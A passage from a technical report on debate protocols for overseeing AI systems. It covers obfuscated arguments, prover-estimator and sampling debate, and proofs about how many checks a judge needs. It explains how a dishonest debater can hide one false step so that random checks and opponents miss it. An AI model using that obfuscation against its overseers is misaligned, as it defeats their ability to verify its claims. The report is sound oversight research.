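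Telling judges to distrust long arguments in which every step matters wouldn't help, because honest arguments are often like that too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already contained around 30 statements. Among the final statements, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100 percent and 96 percent, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater. An expert may also know from long practice that an answer is right, but have no short argument for it that a layperson could follow.

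This evidence comes from a small team trying to break its own rules, and the post gives no failure rates. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden errors. They acknowledge that Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. They added the observation that people could often create such arguments in ordinary language, without cryptography.

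### The chance of catching a single error

The following calculation, which is this report's own, adds Bob's ignorance to the one-check model. Suppose Alice's argument has n steps, exactly one of which is faulty, and the judge can check one step. Bob can locate the error with probability q. Otherwise he has no idea where it is and names a step at random. The check then catches the error with probability

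q + (1 − q)/n.

| Chance that Bob can locate the error | Chance of catching it among 1,000 steps | Chance of catching it among 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50.05% | 50.00% |
| 10% | 10.09% | 10.00% |
| 1% | 1.10% | 1.00% |
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.0001% |

The economic result about an informed opponent corresponds to the top row, where the length of the argument makes no difference. In the bottom row, the debate does no better than a judge who hears only Alice and checks one random step. If Bob fails only because he ran out of time after checking some of the steps, he can guess among the rest, which slightly raises the chance of catching the faulty step, to q + 1/n. He must still check about half of the argument to reach 50 percent.

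For receipts, q depends on what Bob has seen. For computed steps, it also depends on how Alice splits the argument, so the same false claim can give very different values of q. If Alice has to defend "x is prime" by writing out the Miller–Rabin test, with its random choices fixed in advance, Bob can run the test himself and find the line she falsified, so q is 1. If she may instead defend the claim by splitting the possible factors into intervals, q is practically zero.

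The judge can't solve this by giving Bob's protests more or less weight. Suppose a true argument and an obfuscated one look alike, and in both cases Bob says that there is an error he can't locate and names a step at random. The judge sees a difference only if the named step is the faulty one, which happens with probability 1/n. Let μ_T be the chance that the judge wrongly rejects the true argument and μ_F the chance that the judge wrongly accepts the false one. Then

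μ_T + μ_F ≥ 1 − 1/n.

As in the proof for the drawer, this bound comes from imitation, but here both debaters can imitate an honest one. A dishonest Alice can sound like an honest Alice, and a dishonest Bob can sound like an honest Bob who can't find the faulty step. A judge who always sides with Alice in such cases will accept nearly every obfuscated argument, while one who always sides with Bob will reject every true argument of the same form.

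Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if a random search would have a reasonable chance of finding a flaw. The argument must therefore be either short compared with the computation available or robust enough that only many flaws together could make its conclusion wrong. Later protocols have tried to avoid this restriction, either by making Alice use a form of argument in which Bob can always find the error or by letting Bob win without finding it.

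### The price of a full transcript

The doubly-efficient debates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023 take the first approach. Everyone has the procedure's code from the start, so Alice can't choose how to break up the question. An honest Bob can run the procedure himself, so he always has q = 1.

The main drawback is that a suitable transcript has to exist and be short enough to write. The 2023 paper calls it a "key requirement, and limitation" that the debaters be able to produce reasoning that people could have judged correct through careful, possibly very long, analysis. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later gave the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a piece of software. The system would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, where each round expands only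 the claim in dispute, it would have to explain only the parts that came up.

The difference grows quickly with the size of the argument. If Alice splits a claim into ten sub-claims, then each of those into ten more, for ten levels, the full argument ends in ten billion statements. A recursive debate follows a single path of ten choices through them. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with one human judgment, but the debaters would have to work through all ten billion statements, which would usually be infeasible.

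Barnes and Christiano say that judges who rely on debaters limited to P can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. MA is like NP, except that the algorithm checking the proof may toss coins and has a small chance of error. The original hope was for PSPACE, which includes questions whose full arguments are exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano also point out that anyone able to write out and process the whole argument could skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate a human judge check every step. Doubly-efficient debate still has the advantage that a real person can settle the disputed step.

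Many expert conclusions may have no such transcript. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts are justified in being 90 percent confident of an answer much more often than they could write, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The 2023 paper leaves open whether some form of debate could give the honest debater an efficient way to win without a transcript of manageable length.

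### Letting Bob win without finding the error

Prover-estimator debate takes the second approach. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into sub-claims, but Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each one is to be true instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then has to show where his probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a programmer reviewing someone else's code. Finding a bug is hard, but a reviewer can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

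The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies about the claim that Alice just split. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
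5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. After d splits, a human judges the sub-claim that is left, and Alice's last score depends on that judgment.

The score in each round is a multiple of A(v − p). A is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false, and p is Bob's earlier probability. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so Bob loses most for errors at the end, when a human checks them. Alice also receives a small reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability.

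Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten sub-claims, each of those into ten more, and each of those into ten again. Exactly one of the 1,000 final statements is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob knows that the original claim is false, as he would know from the Miller–Rabin test that a number isn't prime, so he gives it a probability of zero. He gives each sub-claim he sees a 90 percent chance of being true in the first round, 99 percent in the second, and 99.9 percent in the third. As long as he combines these probabilities properly, Alice gains nothing on average from comparing one round with the next.

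At the end, Alice can say that 99.9 percent is too low. She will be right 999 times in 1,000 and gain 0.001 each time, but she will lose 0.999 the other time, so her average gain is zero. If she had admitted at the start that the claim was false, she would have received the small opening reward. Under cross-examination, the same argument would have beaten Bob 999 times in 1,000, because he had to point to the error. Now Alice has to find an error in his probabilities, and she loses by default if she can't.

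In more complicated cases, Bob may not know the right probabilities. The soundness proof requires only that Alice can't tell his probabilities from the truth, on average over many questions. The proof constructs such a Bob by starting with one who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If some calculation that uses Alice's strategy can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the true answers, the construction shifts his probabilities toward the truth and repeats the test. For q sub-claims (q is now a count, not a probability), Alice's advantage falls below δ after at most about 2^q/δ² corrections.

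Nobody can carry out this construction, because each correction uses the true answers. It proves only that a Bob of limited size exists. The abstract describes the effort the honest debater needs as comparable to the opponent's, but the bound on Bob's size is

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²),

where n is now the length of the question and η is the extra average score that Alice may keep. Suppose there are three sub-claims per split and five levels, ρ is 1.5, and η is one hundredth of the reward for honesty. The bound is then about 50 billion times the length of the question, before any constant factor, and each unit may involve consulting Alice's strategy. This is an upper limit from a proof, so a trained Bob might need far less. But it means that Alice can use only a few sub-claims in each split, since the factor 2^(3q) is about a billion for ten of them.

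In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study whether debaters can learn to give the right answers when a winning strategy exists. In their model, the debaters don't know exactly how the judge decides and learn only from one verdict per debate. In some cases, opposed debaters never learn to give the right answers, whereas cooperating debaters do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also suspect that an AI system's advantage over people will come less from raw computation than from facts it has learned about the world. A debater with this advantage might know from experience that a conclusion is false and still be unable to name a faulty step.

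### Arguments too fragile to defend

An honest Alice may find it hard to win. Suppose all 1,000 statements in the last example are true, but a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities as before. Alice says that 99.9 percent is too low for one of the statements, and the human confirms that the statement is true. She earns only 0.001, even though Bob's first probability was completely wrong. Because the claim is true only if every statement is true, Bob could deny it by lying only slightly about each one.

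To rule this out, the completeness theorem requires an honest Alice to use a *stable* argument. Let z be the list of true answers to the sub-claims, and let M(z) be the conclusion that follows from them. Now replace z with a random list z′ in which each individual answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such random list,

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε.

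A claim that needs all ten of its sub-claims has ρ = 10. If exactly one of them is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, each is wrong only 10 percent of the time but the conclusion is always wrong. A claim that needs a majority of nine witnesses is much more stable if all nine support it, with ρ = 1.8. To deny it outright, Bob has to suppose that at least five of them are wrong. However he assigns the probabilities, he must give at least one witness at least a 5/9 chance of being wrong. Alice can pick that witness and earn at least 5/9 when the human confirms the testimony.

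If Alice's argument is ρ-stable at every split, Bob never gains overall by lying about the original claim. If his first probability is off by ε, he gains ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ at the start but later loses at least ε/ρᵈ, which is ρ times as much. If Alice can also answer every sub-question she raises, the theorem guarantees her an average score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

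Versions of the paper before July 2026 defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. The original definition used conditional probabilities, the chance that one sub-claim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each sub-claim taken alone. The two can differ greatly. If exactly one of ten sub-claims is false and nobody knows which, each taken alone has a 10 percent chance of being false, but once the other nine are known to be true, the last is certainly false. When Alice picks a sub-claim, the protocol carries forward only Bob's probability for that sub-claim taken alone, so she has to find the error in that probability.

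Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still keep her average score low, so the protocol remains safe but rejects some claims that both debaters know to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this is unavoidable in their protocol because it can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since one bad step can ruin a whole proof. They suggest requiring mathematical proofs to be written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

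Barnes thought the protocol left much of the original problem in place. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she praised the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She and Christiano had described how honest arguments can look just like obfuscated ones. Prover-estimator debate deals with fragile arguments of this kind by rejecting both the honest and the obfuscated ones.

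### A guarantee on average

The soundness guarantee also covers questions only on average. For any strategy that Alice adopts, there is a Bob who keeps her average score to at most

P[Alice answers correctly]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

This guarantee averages over a fixed distribution of questions, so it can hold despite consistent errors on a rare type of question. The economists' mistake probability has the same limitation.

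The order of the words "for any Alice, there is a Bob" also matters, because the proof constructs Bob by testing his probabilities against one particular Alice. A Bob who beats her might lose to a different Alice. The paper therefore uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, a concept from economics in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best response. Here Alice is the leader and Bob is the follower, whereas in Glazer and Rubinstein's model the judge is the leader. The paper proves that if Alice can give a stable argument and answer all of its sub-questions on all but a small enough fraction of questions, then in every approximate equilibrium of this kind she answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. With ε = 0.01, she is right more than 95 percent of the time, but the theorem doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

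Developers would have to imitate this order of play in training. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her latest strategy. The difference in score between honest and dishonest answers also shrinks as the argument gets deeper, so the training signal can be faint. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, developers might need on the order of a million debates to detect the difference, although a random search through ten sub-claims per level would need ten billion.

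In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that removes both restrictions for the same class of stable problems. Its guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob chooses a sub-claim at random, with odds that depend on how the sub-claims support the conclusion, without estimating how likely any of them is to be true.

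## Checking at random: how much one error can change the conclusion

A random check is nearly useless against Alice's drawer because a single false receipt among 1,000 can hide her overspending. Random checks work better when a false conclusion requires many false statements. Suppose Alice claims that most of 60 published papers support a statistical assumption, and names 40 that do. If her claim is false, at most 30 of the papers support the assumption, so at least 10 of the 40 she named do not. Checking one of the 40 at random therefore gives at least a one in four chance of exposing a lie.

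Li and colleagues use a similar example to introduce their October 2026 protocol, in which Bob picks sub-claims at random. His chance of picking a false one depends on the *fractional block sensitivity* (ρ), which measures how easily a few wrong sub-claims can overturn a conclusion.

### Measuring fragility

Let z = (z₁, …, zₙ) be Alice's answers to her n sub-claims, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let f(z) be the conclusion that follows from them. A *sensitive block* is a set of answers that, if all reversed together, would change the conclusion. In the example, the answers for any 10 of the 40 supporting papers form a sensitive block, because reversing them leaves 30 supporting papers out of 60, which is not a majority.

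Two linear programmes define ρ. The first assigns each sensitive block B a weight w(B) ≥ 0 and maximises the total weight, provided that, for each sub-claim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. The second assigns each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 and minimises the total weight, provided that the weights within each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

The first total, Σ w(B), can never exceed the second, Σ tᵢ. This follows from summing w(B) × tᵢ over every block B and every sub-claim i in B. Grouping the terms by block shows that the sum is at least Σ w(B), and grouping them by sub-claim shows that it is at most Σ tᵢ. By linear programming duality, a standard theorem, the largest first total equals the smallest second total, and ρ is this common value. Finding one set of weights for each programme that gives the same total therefore proves that ρ equals that total.

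For the 60 papers, we can split the 40 that Alice named into four separate groups of ten, each with a weight of 1, for a total of 4. In the second programme, each of the 40 papers gets a weight of 1/10, which also totals 4. This meets the condition because every sensitive block includes at least ten of them. The total hardly depends on the number of papers. When Alice says that two thirds of the sub-claims are true, a liar must falsify at least a sixth of all the sub-claims, and 2/3 divided by 1/6 is 4. If she names 66 of 99 papers, the exact figure is 66/17, or about 3.9.

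If all n sub-claims must hold, and Alice says they do, each one is a sensitive block by itself. A weight of 1 on each satisfies both programmes, so ρ = n, which is 1,000 for the drawer.

| The conclusion requires | Alice's answers | Best weights on sub-claims | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| all n sub-claims | all true | 1 on each | n |
| more than half of 60 papers | 40 true | 1/10 on each of the 40 | 4 |
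| more than half of 99 papers | 50 true | 1 on each of the 50 | 50 |
| a genuine dataset, and more than half of 60 papers | dataset genuine, 40 papers true | 1 on the dataset, 1/10 on each of the 40 | 5 |
| all n sub-claims | exactly one false | 1 on the false one | 1 |

The last row has the same rule as the first, but Alice is arguing that the conclusion is false. She needs only one false sub-claim to show this, and checking it is enough to decide the question. In the fourth row, the dataset gets ten times the weight of any paper because an error in it is enough to overturn the conclusion.

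The two sets of weights give strategies for a game in which one player hides errors and the other checks for them. Dividing the first set by ρ gives a random pattern of errors that always overturns the conclusion but affects each sub-claim with probability at most 1/ρ. Dividing the second set by ρ gives a random check that hits any such pattern with probability at least 1/ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ-stability, which an honest Alice needs in prover-estimator debate, is equivalent to a fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ at the true answers.

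### The sampling protocol

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit for ρ. Alice then answers the main question, and the debate goes through d levels. At each level:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says whether each one is true. She loses at once if her answers don't lead to the conclusion she is defending.
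2. Bob solves the second linear programme for her answers. If ρ is above the limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/Σtⱼ, and Alice has to defend her answer to it at the next level.

After d levels, a human judges the one remaining sub-claim, and Alice wins if her answer agrees with the human's.

For example, Bob might draw paper 17 from the 40 that Alice named. She would then have to show that paper 17 is correct and supports the assumption, perhaps by claiming that most later studies of the same question agree with it. Bob would draw one of those studies, and they would continue this way until a specialist could judge a single statement directly.

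An honest Alice wins whatever Bob picks, as long as she can answer her own sub-questions and keep every split within the limit. With 99 sub-claims per split and three levels, she gives 297 answers, although the full argument would end in 970,299 statements.

### The chance of catching a false claim

Suppose Alice is defending a false answer and her split passes both tests. Let B be the set of sub-claims she has answered falsely. B can't be empty, because true answers would have led to a true conclusion. Reversing her answers in B makes them all true and so changes the conclusion, which means that B is a sensitive block. The weights within B therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most the limit ρ. The chance that Bob picks a sub-claim in B is

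(sum of tᵢ over B) / (sum of all tᵢ) ≥ 1/ρ.

If he does, Alice has to defend another false answer at the next level, and the same argument applies. The chance that she is still defending a false answer after d levels is at least 1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ, and the human then rejects it. If one of her splits fails a test along the way, she loses sooner. So whatever Alice does,

P[Alice loses] ≥ ρ⁻ᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. If each split instead produces 99 sub-claims that must all hold, and the limit is high enough to allow this, the guaranteed chance falls to 1 in 970,299. The draw is then no better than picking one of the final statements at random.

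The judge can repeat the debate and reject Alice's claim if she loses even once, because an honest Alice never loses. For a 99 percent chance of catching a false claim, the judge needs 293 debates in the first case and about 4.5 million in the second. A penalty can replace repetition, as it did for the dishonest treasurer. If a successful lie is worth G to Alice, the penalty for losing that makes lying unprofitable is 63 times G in the first case and 970,298 times G in the second.

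The new protocol offers a stronger kind of guarantee than prover-estimator debate, but it does not reduce the work of checking deep arguments. With ρ = 4, checking an argument ten levels deep still takes on the order of a million debates.

The limit on ρ also means that Alice can lose with a true claim. If 50 out of 99 papers support an assumption, one bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 if he didn't know which one to suspect. Under any limit below 50, Alice loses despite telling the truth. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, since people should distrust an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong. This argument is less persuasive for proofs and programs, where people can judge each step quite precisely.

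### Why no protocol can ask far fewer questions

Li and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction. Take a tree of sub-claims in which every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at the true answers. Anyone who wants to decide the main claim with a chance of error of at most ε, where ε is less than 1/2, must ask at least

(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

questions about human judgments. The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees the whole tree, chooses each question in the light of earlier answers, and can talk to Alice as much as they like.

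The argument starts from a world in which the main claim is true. Sensitivities multiply from level to level, so the whole tree has a sensitivity of at least ρᵈ. The first linear programme then gives a random set of judgments. Changing every judgment in the set always makes the main claim false, but any particular judgment is in the set with probability at most ρ⁻ᵈ. Averaged over the random choice of set, a checker who asks m questions therefore asks about a judgment in the set with probability at most mρ⁻ᵈ, so the same bound holds for at least one fixed set. If the human's judgments differ from those in the starting world on exactly that set, the main claim is false, but the checker will notice with probability at most mρ⁻ᵈ.

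For three levels of 60-paper splits with ρ = 4, a checker who is allowed to be wrong a third of the time needs at least 22 questions. The sampling protocol achieves this accuracy with 70 debates, each ending in one human judgment. For three levels of 99 sub-claims that must all hold, the minimum is 323,433 questions.

The limit applies to the total number of questions that Bob and the judge ask, so cross-examination doesn't break it even though its judge asks at most one. In this model, Bob asks the oracle a question whenever he predicts what a person would say.

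The proof treats human judgment as a black box in which one answer reveals nothing about another, and it assumes that all the final questions are different. If 99 sub-claims all led to the same final question, one check would settle them all. Real judgments fall between these two cases. A specialist's verdicts on 99 similar papers probably follow a pattern that an AI system could learn, and the limit doesn't apply to a method that uses the pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that any protocol that does much better will have to drop the black-box assumption.

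### The same rule in an economic model

Glazer and Rubinstein found one case of the sampling rule in 2004, in an example with three facts. Each fact is either good (1) or bad (0), all eight types of speaker are equally likely, and a request is justified if at least two facts are good. Under their best rule, the speaker names two facts. The judge tosses a fair coin to choose one of them, checks it, and accepts the request if that fact is good.

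Under this rule, every speaker with a justified request passes. A speaker with one good fact names it along with a bad one and passes half the time, while a speaker with none always fails. Three types have exactly one good fact, so the expected number of mistakes over the eight types is 1.5, a mistake probability of 3/16.

If a speaker claims (1,1,0) under the sampling protocol, reversing either of the first two answers removes the majority, so each needs a weight of 1. Reversing the third only adds a good fact, so it needs no weight. The weights total ρ = 2, so the protocol checks the three facts with probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 0, exactly as in Glazer and Rubinstein's rule. This match is this report's own observation.

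A speaker could also claim (1,1,1). Reversing one answer still leaves a majority, so a sensitive block must contain at least two facts. The best weights are 1/2 on each fact, which gives ρ = 1.5 and an equal chance of checking any of the three. A speaker with only one good fact would pass a third of the time with this claim but half the time by claiming two. The mistake probability is therefore still 3/16, provided the limit on ρ is at least 2.

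Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better by using three Ls. Each type with two good facts forms an L with the two types that have just one of those facts. Adding up the three inequalities gives

μ₁₁₀ + μ₁₀₁ + μ₀₁₁ + 2(μ₁₀₀ + μ₀₁₀ + μ₀₀₁) ≥ 3.

The judge can satisfy this with the least total error, 1.5, by making a mistake half the time on each type with one good fact. In terms of fractional block sensitivity, the corner of each L is a type with two facts, each a sensitive block by itself, and a judge who checks one learns nothing about the other.

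The two approaches differ when all three facts must be good. Only one of the eight types is then justified. A judge who rejects everyone makes one mistake, and a single L is enough to prove that no rule makes fewer. The sampling rule checks each fact with probability 1/3. It always accepts the honest speaker with three good facts, but it also accepts speakers with two good facts two thirds of the time and those with one good fact a third of the time. This adds up to three mistakes, a mistake probability of 3/8 compared with 1/8 for rejecting everyone.

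The economists' judge minimises the average number of mistakes, so the judge will reject every justified speaker if such speakers are rare enough. The debate protocol guarantees that an honest speaker with a robust enough argument always wins, however rare such speakers are. If the limit on ρ is 2, the protocol would also reject every claim that all three facts are good, because ρ is 3 for that claim. If nine speakers in ten had three good facts, the economists' judge would stop rejecting everyone, but the debate protocol would still reject every such claim.

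A stricter limit doesn't always mean fewer mistakes either. Under the majority rule, lowering the limit from 2 to 1.5 raises the mistake probability from 3/16 to 1/4. A speaker with two good facts now has to claim all three to have any chance, and fails a third of the time, while a speaker with one good fact makes the same claim and passes a third of the time.

### Checking a single speaker

In the sampling protocol, Bob only has to solve a linear programme and make a random draw. For a majority vote, the judge could easily do this alone. This would be useful because, as Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, oversight matters most when developers don't know whether they can trust any AI system.

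In some cases, a judge needs an opponent. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, studied computations that consult a random oracle, a fixed function whose answers are independent random strings. They proved that for any number of steps t, some t-step computations have no proof that a judge can check with a number of oracle questions that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the judge can question the speaker over many rounds and the speaker has limited computing power. A dishonest speaker can follow the honest procedure but pretend that the oracle answered one question differently. If that answer decides the outcome, the judge will notice only by asking the oracle the same question.

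Chen and colleagues avoid this obstacle by considering only *robust* computations, the kind that can tolerate a fraction ε of wrong oracle answers. Their procedure against a speaker with limited computing power works as follows:

1. Alice runs the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents her from changing it later.
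2. She proves, by a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, that a list with this fingerprint leads to her conclusion. The judge doesn't have to read the list.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the judge puts the same questions to the oracle.

If Alice's conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of her answers must be wrong. A judge who asks 2/ε random questions misses every wrong answer with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14 percent. With ε = 1 percent, this takes 200 questions, however long the list is. Chen and colleagues also have a version that works against a speaker with unlimited computing power, but in that version the judge's work grows with the size of the computation.

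According to Li and colleagues, this kind of robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity in which every answer has the same weight. Equal weights can be less effective than unequal ones. In the example with a dataset and 60 papers, a judge who picks one of the 61 sub-claims at random has a 1 in 61 chance of noticing a fake dataset, and the best weights raise this to one in five. The two methods also suit different tasks. Chen and colleagues' method requires a computation that everyone has agreed on in advance, and Alice has to run all of it. In the sampling protocol, she can invent her splits as she goes and expands only the part that Bob picks.

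Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human error, but it doesn't help if the conclusion itself is fragile. Suppose the contract is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve all 1,000 passages. If three lawyers assess each passage, Alice can still hide one bad passage by misreporting two of the 3,000 verdicts. A random check of one verdict then catches her once in 1,500 attempts, compared with once in 1,000 with a single lawyer.

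The judge can avoid the cryptography by controlling the computer that runs Alice. In Guan and colleagues' method, the judge saves Alice's state after she has fixed her list, asks about one entry, then restores the saved state and asks about another. Because of the reset, her answer to one question can't depend on the others, much as when a judge cross-examines separate copies of her. The method works even if Alice has unlimited computing power, but it fails if she can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

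Guan and colleagues tested this with an image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels and is right about 59 percent of the time. Alice's claim was about the majority vote of up to 67 million such guesses, each from a different set of pixels in the same image. Changing the result would typically have required changing about 30 percent of the guesses. To keep the chance of error below one in a trillion, the judge needed only 74 to 80 questions on average, however many guesses there were. But the researchers had selected 50 images for which the vote was correct and fairly robust. The test therefore shows how few questions the judge needs when a task is robust, but not how many real tasks are robust.

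Random checks also have to be unpredictable. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, study short proofs that Alice can update after every step of a long computation. For robust computations, their judge keeps a secret key that hides which answers the judge will check. They prove that without such a secret, a judge who follows a fixed public procedure and has only a short public key can't check the computation with few questions, even if it is a simple majority vote. Alice could predict which answers such a judge would check, just as the treasurer knew which receipt the judge would always check.

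### Answers with more structure

Two other results allow a single speaker to defend even a fragile conclusion. Both require more from the oracle.

In the first, by Chen and colleagues, the oracle must be a polynomial of low degree, meaning a formula with no powers above some modest number k. Two different polynomials in one variable of degree at most k can agree at no more than k points. Alice encodes her list of questions as a polynomial G and the answers as a polynomial F, and sends fingerprints of both. If every answer is right, F(u) equals the oracle's answer to G(u) at every point u. If even one is wrong, these are two different polynomials and disagree almost everywhere. The judge picks a random u and asks the oracle a single question. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, the two different polynomials could agree at no more than 100 million points, so a judge choosing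 from 2¹²⁸ points has almost no chance of picking one of them.

This is consistent with the earlier limits because the oracle is no longer a black box. A formula ties each answer to all the others, so an error in one place shows up nearly everywhere. But G(u) is almost never a real question. Programmers can extend a database to give answers at such points, but a lawyer can't assess a number that doesn't stand for any passage. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

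The second result uses digital signatures. Suppose every shop signs its receipts with a signature that anyone can check but nobody else can forge. Alice could then give the judge one short proof that she has 1,000 validly signed receipts that add up to less than the limit. Goldwasser and Kalai construct proofs of this kind for any computation whose oracle signs its answers. The judge never queries the oracle, even if the conclusion depends on every answer.

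Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, describe signatures as an alternative to the two earlier ways around the impossibility result, which rely on an honest opponent and a robust computation. With signatures, the judge has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret. Chiesa et al. suggest that a physician could sign medical judgments and a laboratory could sign test results.

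That works well for records that already exist, such as receipts, but not when the aim is to save human effort. To prove that a lawyer would approve all 1,000 passages of a contract, Alice would need 1,000 signed verdicts, so the lawyer would have to read the whole contract, whereas a debate needs at most one verdict.

### What an opponent still adds

An opponent is most valuable in cases like the contract, where one error can change the conclusion, the verdicts have no known formula, and nobody has signed them.

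Even in the sampling protocol, Bob doesn't have to choose at random. Honest play by Alice wins against any choice he makes, so the rules can safely let him name a sub-claim that he knows is false. Random sampling only sets a minimum for his chance of success. Suppose that at each level he recognises a false sub-claim half the time, and otherwise samples. The chance of catching Alice over d levels is then at least

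(1/2 + 1/(2ρ))ᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is about 24 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for sampling alone. For three levels of 99 sub-claims that must all hold, it is about 13 percent, compared with one in 970,299. Bob's knowledge makes a far greater difference to the fragile argument, which a limit on ρ would normally exclude. But a protocol that admitted such arguments would depend on Bob recognising the false sub-claims, and Alice could again choose a split in which he can't recognise them.

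## What the judge must believe, commit to and get right

Checking only one thing saves the judge time, but the judge may need to know how common each type of speaker is and may have to carry out checks that seem pointless at the time. The judge must also get the answer right when checking.

### How the best rule depends on the prior

Suppose an employer wants only workers who did well in both of two earlier jobs, but can phone only one former boss. By the L-principle, the chances of a mistake about three groups (workers who did well in both jobs, only in the first, and only in the second) must add up to at least 1. The employer does best by always being wrong about the smallest group and never about the other two. The table shows three possible priors, meaning beliefs held before anyone speaks about how common each group is.

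| Did well in both | Only in the first | Only in the second | In neither | Best rule | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% | phone the first boss | 10% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | phone the second boss | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | reject everyone | 10% |

An employer who believes the first row when the second is true will phone the wrong boss and misjudge 30 percent of applicants instead of 10 percent.

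The losses from different mistakes matter in the same way. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that their results still hold if you multiply each type's probability by the loss from a mistake about that type. In the first row, if hiring someone who did well only in the first job does four times as much harm as any other mistake, that group's weight rises from 10 to 40, and the employer should then phone the second boss.

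If all mistakes count equally, the judge can be indifferent between rules that treat honest speakers very differently. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a speaker has two numbers from 1 to 5, and their request is justified if the numbers add up to 6, 8 or 10. A judge who asks for both numbers and checks one at random makes eight mistakes over the 25 types, and so does a judge who accepts anyone who can show a 5. But the first judge accepts all nine justified types, while the second rejects four of them.

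An employer who doesn't know the prior can still limit the chance of a mistake for each type. When a candidate claims to have done well in both jobs, the employer rejects with probability 1/3 and phones each boss with probability 1/3. Every type then faces at most a 1/3 chance of a mistake, and the L-principle shows that no rule can guarantee a lower limit. The same reasoning, applied to this report's earlier bound for n facts that must all be good, gives a limit of (n − 1)/(2n − 1). For 1,000 receipts, the limit is just under 50 percent, which is little better than a judge without a prior could do by tossing a coin.

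Cross-examination needs no prior because an informed opponent exposes every false claim, however rare.

### Why the economic judge keeps to the rule

Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the judge is bound by the rule. But a judge who hears a claim and works out who is likely to be making it might prefer to break the rule. They call a rule *credible* if the speaker has a best strategy that gives the judge no reason to break the rule, and they prove that their optimal rule is credible.

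The proof uses the dual of the linear programme, a second programme with the same optimal value. The dual gives each L a weight λ and maximises the total weight. For each type x, the weights of the Ls that contain x add up to at most pₓ, the probability of that type. The solution also gives the speakers' strategy. Justified speakers tell the truth. For each L that contains an unjustified type x, a speaker of that type imitates the L's justified member with probability λ/pₓ. The rest of the time, the speaker admits to being unjustified.

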